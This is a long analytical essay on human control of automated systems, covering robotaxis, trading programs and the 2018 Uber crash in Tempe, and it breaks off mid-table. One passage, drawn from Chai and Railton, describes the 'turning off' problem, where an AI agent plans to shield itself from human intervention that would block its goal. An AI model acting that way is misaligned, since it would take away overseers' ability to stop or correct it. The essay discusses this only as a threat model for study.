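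Speed and opacity can prevent a supervisor from controlling a single machine. The sociologist Charles Perrow explained how control can fail across a whole system, even when trained people operate it. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and published it in 1984 as *Normal Accidents*. He calls a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody anticipated, and tightly coupled if it has little slack. According to a summary of the book on the patient-safety site PSNet, a tightly coupled process must finish within a certain time once it has started.

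Either property alone is manageable. According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, a dam is tightly coupled but simple, so if it fails, people can at least see why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a colleague can take over from an absent teacher and the dean can reverse a bad decision. When a system has both properties, small failures can combine and spread before its operators understand what is happening. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because the possibility of them is built into the system, however rare they are.

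The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them by itself. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor's core melted, and the rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong. The operators had authority over the plant throughout, and no machine had replaced them, but they lost control because they could not tell what their actions would do.

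In Perrow's theory, safeguards added to keep control also make a system more complex, so they can create new kinds of accident. Princeton University Press's page for *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Perrow also found a conflict over who should be in charge. A tightly coupled system needs fast decisions from the top, where people can see the whole system, but a complex one needs operators on the spot who are free to respond to events nobody at the top foresaw. It is hard to organise a company both ways at once.

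The theory fits financial markets better than road driving. *Accidents, Normal* lists banking and financial systems as complex and tightly coupled, and suggests global financial markets as a recent addition to the risky systems. Its chart of industries does not include road driving. A single robotaxi seems loosely coupled to the traffic around it, since it can usually pull over while other drivers go past. A fleet that runs one version of the software has less margin for error, because every car may have the same fault at once. Perrow lists such shared connections among the features of a complex system.

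### How far to hand over

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry to AI agents, arguing that the risks to people grow as users cede more control to them. It sets out five levels according to who controls what. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, people decide which functions exist, and the system decides which to use, when and how. At the fifth, the system writes and runs new code beyond the constraints that people set, and the paper lists the system alone as being in control.

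Mitchell and colleagues want developers to stop short of that fifth level. People can write guardrails only for the actions they foresee, but an agent that writes its own code can keep creating processes that the guardrails don't cover. They accept semi-autonomous systems, which they think offer a better balance of benefit and risk. A robotaxi that chooses among manoeuvres and a market maker that adjusts its quotes by a fixed rule both seem to fall below the fifth level, so the argument against full autonomy does not apply to them.

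The paper's evidence is also weaker than its conclusion. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed product descriptions, news articles and research, then reasoned about how more autonomy would affect a list of values, such as privacy and safety, but they did not count accidents. A drunk person who takes a robotaxi home instead of driving gives up all control over the driving, and the risk to other people probably falls.

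Their historical example, from 1980, has a similar problem. Computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. This is a good argument for keeping a human in the loop when there is time to check. But the computers could only raise an alarm, not decide to strike back, so the episode can't show what happens when people delegate such decisions.

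### The replies

Defenders of delegation can answer that people accepted the speed when they delegated the task. A company that puts a driverless car on the road knows that nobody will approve each braking decision, so it tests the braking beforehand. People also choose how fast these systems act. A trading firm can slow its program down, and an exchange can pause trading with a circuit breaker.

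Defenders of delegation can answer concerns about opacity by citing Chai and Railton, who observe that human minds are opaque too, even to their owners, yet people live together fairly safely. Researchers can also probe an artificial network in ways they can't probe a person. Chai and Railton think that the greatest threat for now may come from how humans design, train, use and misuse AI systems, and that regulation remains possible in several areas.

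Perrow's theory also gives them some support. *Accidents, Normal* reports that almost all the systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have since become simpler or looser. Air traffic control, for example, gained slack once rules on separation and narrow routes were technically feasible. The entry also does not count the best-known disasters after 1984 as true system accidents. Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of the *Challenger* shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill all involved large, avoidable human mistakes. Perrow recommends abandoning, scaling back or redesigning the systems with the worst potential, and each of these remedies requires that someone still have the power to carry it out.

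But people may not use that power. The same entry describes competition pushing companies to run risky systems faster and harder, and Chai and Railton describe heavy investment and commercial rivalry driving AI forward despite calls to slow down. If only one firm slows its trading program, it may lose trades to the others.

Critics of the delegation view can also accept that people set the limits but question how much those limits achieve. A robotaxi's design prevents it from climbing a wall, but not from killing a pedestrian. A less obvious example is a faulty trading program that keeps buying 200 shares at $100.02 and selling them at $99.98. Each round trip loses $8 before fees. At 500 round trips a second, the firm loses $4,000 a second, or $40,000 if a supervisor takes ten seconds to reach the kill switch. A limit of 5,000 shares on the program's holding would never block an order, because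 the program never holds more than 200. A limit on losses would stop the program, but someone would have to foresee the need for one.

Critics can also draw on Bradshaw and colleagues, who concede that a machine can perform superbly within its competence and then fail when circumstances push it outside. They describe machines that don't show what they are doing or why, and people whom automation has left so uninvolved that they lack the context to make decisions. Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about such "ironies" of automation in 1983. Bradshaw and colleagues treat these problems as reasons to design machines that work better with people, but the same problems give a supervisor who has to use today's machine reason to doubt that supervision will work.

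The hardest objection for the delegation view to answer is that each company delegates separately. Even if every trading firm chooses sensible goals and limits for its own program, the programs can together cause a fall in prices that no firm chose and none can stop alone. Johnson and Verdicchio are right that there are people behind every program, but that doesn't mean that any of them, or all of them together, decided on the result.

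Both sides also sometimes conflate control with safety. Chai and Railton point out that the world would be no safer if capable AI systems obeyed malicious users completely. A robotaxi that drove through red lights on request would give its passenger more control but put everyone else in more danger.

### Giving up control, lacking it and being unable to regain it

Much of the disagreement comes from using "loss of control" for three situations. In the first, people give up control by choosing to stop making a decision themselves. A passenger does this by getting into a robotaxi, and a firm does it by letting a program trade without approval. It may be a bad choice, but it is usually reversible, since the passenger can take a bus tomorrow and the firm can require approval again.

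Someone lacks control at a given moment if they cannot change what the system is doing. Nobody in a car can stop an airbag as it opens, and a trader cannot withdraw a quote that another program has already accepted. Institutional control can continue during such moments, which is why defenders of delegation are not much troubled by speed. The lack of momentary control matters more the longer it lasts and the more damage is possible in that time.

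The most serious of the three is being unable to regain control, when a person tries to stop or redirect the system and fails. Chai and Railton describe one way this could happen, the "turning off" problem, in which an AI agent plans to protect itself from human intervention because intervention would keep it from its goal. The agent needs only a goal and the ability to plan around obstacles, not a fear of death. Chai and Railton also say it is probably wishful to think that people can control the development or use of highly capable agents indefinitely, but that is a forecast about future systems. An ordinary market-making program with a fixed rule makes no plans, and a robotaxi plans only for the road ahead. If people failed to regain control of either one, the cause would more likely be a technical fault, such as a lost radio link or a kill switch that missed some of the orders.

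Regaining control of a machine also doesn't undo what it has done. A kill switch stops new orders but leaves the firm with the shares it has already bought. Shneiderman notes that high-frequency trading programs have caused flash crashes, sudden price falls that led to billions of dollars in losses within minutes, but that market managers with good records of the trades can often repair the damage. Nobody can reverse a collision with a cyclist, so a ten-second lapse that is tolerable in trading can be disastrous in driving.

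### Four questions of fact

Evidence can settle much of the dispute, because the two views imply different answers to four questions. The answers may differ between self-driving cars and automated trading.

- **Can a supervisor act in time?** This depends on how many seconds the supervisor has, and on whether someone who has watched a machine run smoothly for hours is still ready to use them. If supervisors often fail, the delegation view has to rest on institutions alone.
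- **Can institutions limit and stop the systems?** A power to withdraw a fleet or cancel orders counts for little if the company learns of the fault too late, or if the regulator lacks the information or the will to act. The delegation view needs cases in which limits held and shutdowns worked.
- **What happens when systems interact?** If many separately controlled programs or cars produce only small disturbances that die out, Perrow's theory has little bearing on them. If they produce large failures that no single operator caused, good control of each machine is not enough.
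- **Does someone answer for harm?** Johnson and Verdicchio hold that releasing a machine capable of hurting people is a human act, for which the people who release it are responsible. Chai and Railton raise the case of an accident involving a car that had met every safety standard, with a human "co-pilot" who had taken due care. People who delegate a task normally answer for how it turns out, so if nobody answers for that accident, it is hard to go on calling the arrangement delegation.

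## The view that control means responding to human reasons

The dispute over delegation is mostly about powers such as limiting a machine, stepping in or switching it off. Another group of writers, many of them at Delft University of Technology, think that a person can hold such a power and still lack control, or have control from far away. For them, meaningful human control depends on whether the machine's conduct responds to human reasons, and whether somebody understands that conduct and accepts responsibility for it.

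The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics feared that such weapons would kill civilians unlawfully and that nobody would be responsible. The campaign group Article 36 proposed the principle that humans, not computers, must stay in control of decisions to use lethal force. Many scholars and officials accepted the principle but disagreed about what it required. Some thought a person had to decide on each attack shortly before it happened. Others thought commanders who followed NATO's targeting procedures had enough control even if nobody was involved at the moment of attack.

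*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines control in a way that engineers could design for. It begins with people who are present but not in control. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but he lacks the information to judge whether to press it. Another soldier may have the information but misjudge what the weapon can do.

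### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their idea of control from a theory of moral responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if she has "guidance control" over it. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, meaning that in a fairly broad range of circumstances it would lead her to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. A man with severe agoraphobia may see someone collapse in the street and know that he ought to help, yet be unable to leave the house. He is excused because his phobia stops him from acting on that reason.

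The process must also be the person's own. She makes it her own by recognising that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for them. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter has chosen to rely on the coin, and can't blame it for the result. A brainwashed person may still respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's.

The theory is compatibilist, meaning that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, so responsibility doesn't depend on a special human power that disappears as soon as a machine takes over a decision. A person can also have guidance control without being able to bring about a different result. Suppose a learner driver turns right because that is her way home. Her instructor has a second set of controls and would have forced the car right if she had tried to go left. The learner still guided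 the car, even though she could not have gone left.

### Tracking and tracing

To apply the theory to machines, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act. They turn the requirement to respond to reasons into the tracking condition, under which a system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. They take the term "tracking" from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if her belief would have been different had the facts been different. A weapon tracks the presence of children at a target if it registers them when they are there and not when they are absent. To meet the condition, it must also hold its fire when its users have reason to spare them.

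The requirement of ownership becomes the tracing condition. Philosophers already use tracing to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash he was in no state to avoid. His responsibility goes back to his decision to drink. With an autonomous system, responsibility may go back to someone else. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may fairly hold her responsible for those effects.

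The condition fails if different people hold the two kinds of understanding. Programmers may know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to provide people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as someone to blame afterwards. This may require new training, licences and liability rules.

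### From immediate intentions to social norms

A car on a public road could respond to many people's reasons. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) begins with an older account by the psychologist John Michon, who divided driving into strategic planning of the trip, tactical manoeuvres such as overtaking, and operational control of the wheel and pedals. If performing any of these tasks counts as control, someone who only picks a destination controls the car, even if she understands little of what happens next. The software would also count as a controller, although it can't bear responsibility.

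Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order human reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. The closest are immediate intentions, such as a driver's intention to brake now. Her plan to reach the station by six is more distant, and the aims of designers and policymakers and the norms of a society are more distant still. These distant reasons can still reach the car through its software or through the road itself. For example, a traffic light reflects the intentions of the people who designed the junction. A reason does not automatically deserve more weight because it is more immediate.

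### A late passenger and a speed limit

Suppose Nadia's car can drive itself or let her drive. Her train leaves in ten minutes from a station ten kilometres away, and the speed limit is 50 kilometres per hour. At that speed the trip takes twelve minutes, so she tells the car to do 70. The car instead finds an eight-kilometre route and keeps to 50, which gets her there in just under ten minutes if there are no delays.

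The car has responded to Nadia's plan and to the legislators' reasons for the limit, but not to her immediate intention to speed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept this, because they think an automated car should always be able to comply with the traffic rules and sometimes with unwritten conventions, but perhaps not with one driver's personal interpretation of them. To test for tracking, we change the reasons and see whether the car's behaviour changes too. If the town lowers the limit to 30 beside a school, the car should slow down. A car that copies the speed of the vehicle in front might also have done 50 on this trip, but it would do 70 behind someone doing 70, so it doesn't track the limit.

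Now suppose the car sometimes misses temporary speed signs at roadworks. The manufacturer's engineers know this, but the terms of use make Nadia responsible for the car's speed. She knows she is responsible but believes the car reads every sign. Tracing fails because nobody both understands the fault and accepts responsibility for what it may cause. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warn of this division between makers and drivers of cars with two modes.

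Nadia might have her hand on the wheel when the car enters the roadworks at 50 and misses a sign for 30. She could brake, but she trusts the car and has not noticed the sign either. Her ability to brake does not make the car's speed respond to the reason for the lower limit. If the car instead receives temporary limits from the road authority, an official who has never seen the car can make it slow down. If an engineer also understands the system and accepts responsibility for what it does, both conditions for control are met, even while Nadia is asleep.

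The power to stop a machine still matters on this account. If Nadia falls ill, there is a strong reason to pull over, and a car that cannot respond to it fails to track human reasons. Designers can also improve tracking without changing the car. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving automated vehicles separate lanes if they can't deal safely with cyclists.

The Delft research concerns cars, but the conditions also apply to trading. The faulty program that lost $8 on each round trip never exceeded its limit of 5,000 shares. If the firm set that limit to contain its losses, the program followed the rule without responding to the reason for it. A trader ready to use the kill switch could have stopped the program, but her presence alone would not have made its trades track the firm's reasons.

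### Whose reasons count

People's reasons conflict, and the tracking condition doesn't say whose should prevail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit this. They say that deciding which reasons are relevant means deciding which norms the system should follow, and that people can disagree about those norms while agreeing on the definition of control.

They also distinguish control from good conduct. A commander may knowingly use a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war because she wants to carry out an unlawful attack. On their account, she has meaningful human control because the weapon responds to her reasons and she understands what she is doing. This is a sensible judgement about responsibility, but it fits poorly with the requirement to track the relevant moral reasons. If the commander's bad reasons can count as relevant, then perhaps the reasons of a manufacturer that deliberately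 builds cars to break the speed limit can too.

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to remove an ambiguity of this kind by distinguishing the reasons that move someone to act from normative reasons, which really count in favour of the action. Nadia's hurry moves her to speed, but it may not justify speeding. Veluwenkamp argues that a system must track normative reasons, and that designing it to track the wrong kind of reason is morally problematic.

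*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* also describes a drawback of this solution. Tracking can help determine who is responsible only if some reasons belong to particular people, as when a parent has a special reason to look after her own child. Many versions of consequentialism, the view that only results matter morally, hold that everyone ultimately has the same reasons. If they are right, knowing which reasons a car tracks would not help identify the person responsible for it. A defender of meaningful human control must either reject those theories or make tracking less important in assigning responsibility.

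Engineers still have to make a car choose. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, built a method for scoring possible paths and tried it in a simulation. A car is behind a cyclist doing 5 kilometres per hour on a rural road where overtaking is illegal, with no oncoming traffic. The policymaker cares about lane rules and the driver about time. The cyclist wants space and doesn't want a car behind her for long. Formulas score each path from 0 to 1 for each person at every moment, and the method averages the scores over the trip and combines them:

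*Total = B × (w₁ × policymaker's score + w₂ × driver's score + w₃ × cyclist's score)*

The weights *w* add up to 1. *B* is a balance factor, which equals 1 if all three people have the same weight and 0 if any person's weight is 0. With equal weights, the closest of three overtaking paths scored highest, and staying behind the cyclist scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could change which path scores highest.

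Suppose, with invented figures, that a close pass scores 0.6 for the policymaker, 0.9 for the driver and 0.5 for the cyclist, while staying behind scores 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. With equal weights, the pass wins by 0.67 to 0.60. If the policymaker's weight rises to a half and the other two fall to a quarter each, staying behind wins by 0.70 to 0.65, before the balance factor is applied. That factor, now about 0.6, penalises lopsided weights, but it multiplies both totals and so can't change which path the car takes once someone has set the weights.

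Suryana and colleagues give no rule for setting the weights. They also treat compliance with the lane rule as a matter of degree, though they acknowledge that the police may not. A regulator could use the method to see how a car's driving balances obeying the law against saving a passenger time, without the company's source code. But choosing that balance remains a political decision. This weakens meaningful human control as a purely factual test, because two people could agree on everything a car does and still disagree about whether it is under control. For a speed limit, at least, a legislature has already made the decision.

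### Whether tracking is just good performance

A critic may ask what talk of reasons adds if a car already obeys the law, avoids cyclists and gets people to the station. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply with the example of an image classifier that had learned to distinguish wolves from huskies. It gave good results but tracked the wrong property. It relied on snow, which appeared in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky standing in snow as a wolf.

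The critic can answer that the classifier's failure is just poor performance on a wider set of pictures. That seems right, and tracking and performance differ less as the test becomes more varied. But they still differ, because a car with a perfect safety record would fail the tracking condition if it kept driving at 50 after the town lowered the limit to 30. A reliable car that nobody understood would fail the tracing condition.

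Tests of vision-language models produced a result similar to the snow example. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) showed three of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models a scene with a cyclist ahead, a double solid line and no oncoming traffic. The car had been behind the cyclist for 24 seconds. In an earlier study, most experts on automated vehicles recommended overtaking in this situation, although it is illegal. Some prompts listed thirteen kinds of reason, such as safety, legality, comfort and fairness, and told the model to put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the rest against one another. The table shows how many times out of 30 runs each model chose to overtake.

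| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons supplied | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, with step-by-step thinking | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, with a comparison of both options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

The added text clearly changed the decisions, but it is less clear that the models responded to the reasons in it. Suryana and colleagues always supplied all thirteen reasons together, so the models may have responded mainly to being told that legality was open to trade-offs. And if an automated car should always obey the traffic rules, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest, the models that stayed behind the line were already tracking the relevant reason.

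The team then added an oncoming car to the scene and varied the conditions, with 30 runs for each combination. They used GPT-4.1 with the prompt that compared both options, partly because it had agreed best with the experts. A statistical model of the results estimated a 12.4% chance of overtaking when the oncoming car was 1.7 seconds from a collision and a 74.3% chance when it was 8.5 seconds away. The chance should rise in this way if the system tracks safety. A vehicle waiting behind raised the 12.4% to 34.9%, and a passenger in a hurry lowered it to 5.6%. The researchers had expected the hurry to encourage overtaking. Whether its effect counts as a failure depends on whether a passenger's hurry is a good reason to cross a solid line.

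The length of the explanation had an even larger effect. In an earlier check with the oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, GPT-4.1 overtook in 28 of 30 runs when its explanation could be any length, and in none when the explanation was limited to a few sentences. That limit has no bearing on whether a car should overtake a cyclist. Newer models may be more consistent, but if such an irrelevant change can reverse the decision, agreement with experts under one prompt is poor evidence of tracking. The longer answers also took nearly 20 seconds on average, far longer than the 8.5 seconds available.

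### Whether anyone can check the conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". But tracking covers situations that have never arisen, and testers can only sample them. Someone also has to decide how reliable the responses must be, and the standard may differ between a hospital robot and a shop robot. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio make the task easier by treating tracking and tracing as matters of degree. A tester could then report that a car responds to permanent speed limits but often misses temporary ones.

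Another way to check is to measure what the people involved do and also ask them about it. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a force-feedback steering wheel. The speed was fixed, so they could only steer. In "haptic shared control", the driver and the automation applied force to the wheel at the same time. In "traded control", the automation steered until the driver turned the wheel firmly enough to take over, and resumed soon after the driver let go. Each person did four trials in each mode. In every trial, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash.

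Shared control did better on four of the eight predicted differences in behaviour. Drivers reacted sooner, used less maximum force, kept a larger safety margin from the motorcyclist and intervened more often. After each trial they also rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control" from 1 to 10. George and colleagues had predicted fifteen links between these ratings and the drivers' behaviour, but found evidence for only one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her intentions. Fifteen tests can easily produce one positive result by chance, but this one remained significant after the usual correction for that.

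However, the automation followed a recorded path and never adapted to the driver, so it could not have understood anyone. The feeling of being understood apparently depended on how hard the wheel pushed back. Drivers who reacted more slowly also tended to report more control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted. That result is weaker, though, and would not hold after the same correction. The researchers warn that drivers may feel in control when they can do little to affect the outcome. Their sample was small and came from the university's students and researchers, and they offer the experiment mainly as a trial of the method.

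Drivers gave high ratings for responsibility in both modes. The researchers had told them beforehand that the system might fail and that they would have to intervene, and George and colleagues think this instruction was enough to make them feel responsible. A manufacturer could produce the same feeling with a warning on the dashboard. To satisfy the tracing condition through the driver, the manufacturer would also have to make sure she understood what the car could and could not do. An examiner could test that by asking her, before she drives, which road signs the car is likely to miss.

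## Whether a human supervisor can step in in time

A driver may know which road signs her car tends to miss and still be looking elsewhere when it misses one. Supervision works only if she notices the fault, decides what to do and acts before anyone is hurt. Long before self-driving cars existed, psychologists doubted that people could do this reliably.

### Why good automation makes poor supervisors

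*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses the control of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic controls and take over when they fail. As the automation works better, the operator has to take over less often and gets worse at it.

Part of the problem is lost skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After only watching for long enough, an expert may handle the plant like a beginner. She also has to take over when something has gone wrong, when controlling the plant takes more skill than usual.

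A supervisor may also lack a sense of what the system has been doing. Bainbridge reports that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act on much less information. On a motorway, for example, a driver might not know that a motorcycle has been in the next lane for the past minute.

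Citing experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Plant managers tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. A lane-keeping system might steer against the pull of a soft tyre, so that the driver doesn't feel the pull until the system can no longer correct for it.

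When a computer decides faster than its human supervisor and uses more information, the supervisor cannot check each decision as it is made and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", and the description fits a trader watching a market-making program quite well. However, her paper is mostly argument, and the half-hour limit on attention applies to dull displays. City traffic gives a driver more to look at, so it may hold the driver's attention for longer.

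### How long drivers take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In a typical experiment, a car drives itself until an obstacle appears or an alert signals the driver to take over, and researchers time how long the driver takes to brake, steer or press a button. The average take-over time across all experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

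Drivers of Level 2 systems, who are supposed to be watching the road, took 2.14 seconds on average to take over, compared with 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above. Drivers holding a phone or another device took 3.61 seconds, and those with free hands took 2.54. Studies that compared the two directly found that holding a device added 1.33 seconds, while a visual task on a fixed screen added 0.29. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over. A few studies also found that drivers took over about 1.4 seconds faster when alerted by a sound or vibration than by a purely visual alert.

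A slower response is not always worse. Drivers with more time available took 1.35 seconds longer to respond on average, and Zhang and colleagues think they used the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their position. Some of the fastest responses involved dangerously hard braking or steering.

These averages are a poor guide to the drivers most likely to crash. They leave out people who did not react at all, and a driver who has fallen asleep may never respond. Only five of the studies used a real car. Simulators may slow people's reactions because nobody is in danger, but most of the studies also tested the same people repeatedly, which makes them react faster. For such reasons, Zhang and colleagues decline to say how much time would be safe.

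Many experiments give drivers seven seconds to take over, according to *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025). That leaves 4.3 seconds to spare for a driver who needs 2.7, but only one second for a driver who needs six. The paper proposes that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin, up to a fixed maximum. This could help slower drivers if the car detects the problem early enough to give them the extra time.

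Some failures come with no alert, like the ones George and colleagues staged in their simulator. But each of those drives lasted only about 103 seconds and the drivers knew to expect trouble, so the experiment can't show how a driver would respond to the first fault in six months of commuting.

### Metres and orders

At 120 kilometres per hour, a car travels 33.3 metres a second. The table compares this with the hypothetical faulty trading program described earlier, which loses $4,000 a second. The program makes 500 round trips a second, each requiring two orders, for a total of 1,000 orders a second.

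| Delay before a person acts | Distance the car covers | Orders sent | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 seconds (average for braking at a red stop sign in one experiment) | 29 m | 870 | $3,480 |
| 2.72 seconds (average takeover time) | 91 m | 2,720 | $10,880 |
| 3.61 seconds (average with a handheld device) | 120 m | 3,610 | $14,440 |
| 7 seconds (a common time allowance) | 233 m | 7,000 | $28,000 |

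Once the driver responds, the car takes another 79 metres to stop under firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, so the average driver needs about 170 metres in all.

Before stepping in, a trader has to work out whether the losses come from a fault or from ordinary market movements. That can take far longer than seven seconds, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. An automatic limit that stopped the program once it had lost $10,000 would act after 2.5 seconds, sooner than the average driver in these studies touched a control.

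### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Chesterman describes her as the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The account below follows its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

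The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was doing roughly 45 miles per hour.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassified her as an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
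| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path; steering around her was no longer possible |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounded as the system began a plan to slow down gradually |

Each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded its record of where she had been. Without a history of her steady movement across the road, it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it could not have assigned her the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, because its designers had not included that goal for pedestrians.

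Two design choices explain why the car did not brake hard in the last 1.2 seconds. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so they made the software wait one second after detecting an emergency before it braked. During that second, the software rechecked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but no sound alerted her. The software was also designed to brake hard after this delay only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it could not, so the car did not brake hard even to soften the impact, and it hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

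The operator, whom prosecutors later charged, had a television show streaming on her phone. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone, including 23 glances in the three minutes before the crash. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

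The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. In a police test on the same road, an officer could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet away, a distance that a car travelling at 45 miles per hour covers in nearly ten seconds. The officer was driving at 5 miles per hour and knew what to look for, but even half that distance would have given the operator almost five seconds.

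The NTSB also faulted Uber for not doing enough about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. This operator had already completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber had originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events, but in autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Cameras recorded operators, but managers rarely checked the video, usually only after someone had reported a problem, even though they had caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018.

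Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off the braking without fully replacing it. It also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of the tests.

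The operator's distraction was serious, but Uber's plan required her to do more than stay ready for an alarm. Even if the car had alerted her as soon as it recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds would have been too short for the average Level 2 driver to respond. While the software still showed no emergency, she had to spot Herzberg and realise that the car would not stop. Chesterman observes that the car was in theory at Level 2 but that she behaved as if it were at Level 3. He doubts that people whose hands are off the wheel can stay attentive enough to act as a backup, and notes that several carmakers had already said they would skip Level 3.

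### What watching the driver can fix

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and began monitoring operators' attention during drives. The crash data give a rough idea of what such monitoring might have achieved. If a camera had sounded an alarm once the operator in the crash had looked down for two seconds, the car would have been about 76 metres from the point of impact at that moment. At the average Level 2 response time of 2.14 seconds, it would have travelled another 43 metres before she acted. The police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, so it would have stopped in about 22 metres, 11 metres before the point of impact. If she had taken 3.61 seconds, the average for people holding devices, she would have had only about 4 metres in which to brake.

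Monitoring can therefore bring a driver's eyes back to the road while there is still time to act, but it can't make her understand what she sees. She can look straight ahead while thinking about something else, much as Bainbridge's operators copied readings without taking them in. Monitoring also doesn't restore skills a driver has lost through lack of practice, or give more time to a driver who is already watching when the car suddenly swerves.

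### When supervision works

The same operator had responded much better about 19 minutes before the crash. When the car alerted her that its automated system was disengaging, she took the wheel three seconds later. She knew from the alert what she had to do, and she had enough time to do it.

Bainbridge thought human supervision could still work if a process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A process that can fail disastrously within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response. In her view, if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Between these extremes, people can learn set responses, but they need frequent practice on a realistic simulator.

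Supervision depends on four conditions. The supervisor needs a warning she will notice and enough time to respond, even if she reacts slowly. She needs recent practice in running the system by hand and in dealing with its failures. She must also be able to stop the system safely, and her employer must let her do so. Driving and trading meet these conditions to varying degrees.

| | Level 2 car | Level 3 car | Market-making program |
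|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Often none | Yes, if the car recognises the problem | Yes, if software tracks losses and positions |
| Time | Sometimes less than a second | At least several seconds after a request | None for a single quote; sometimes minutes for a growing position |
| Practice | Some, from ordinary driving, but little with failures | Less if the driver rarely drives by hand | Depends on whether the firm rehearses shutdowns |
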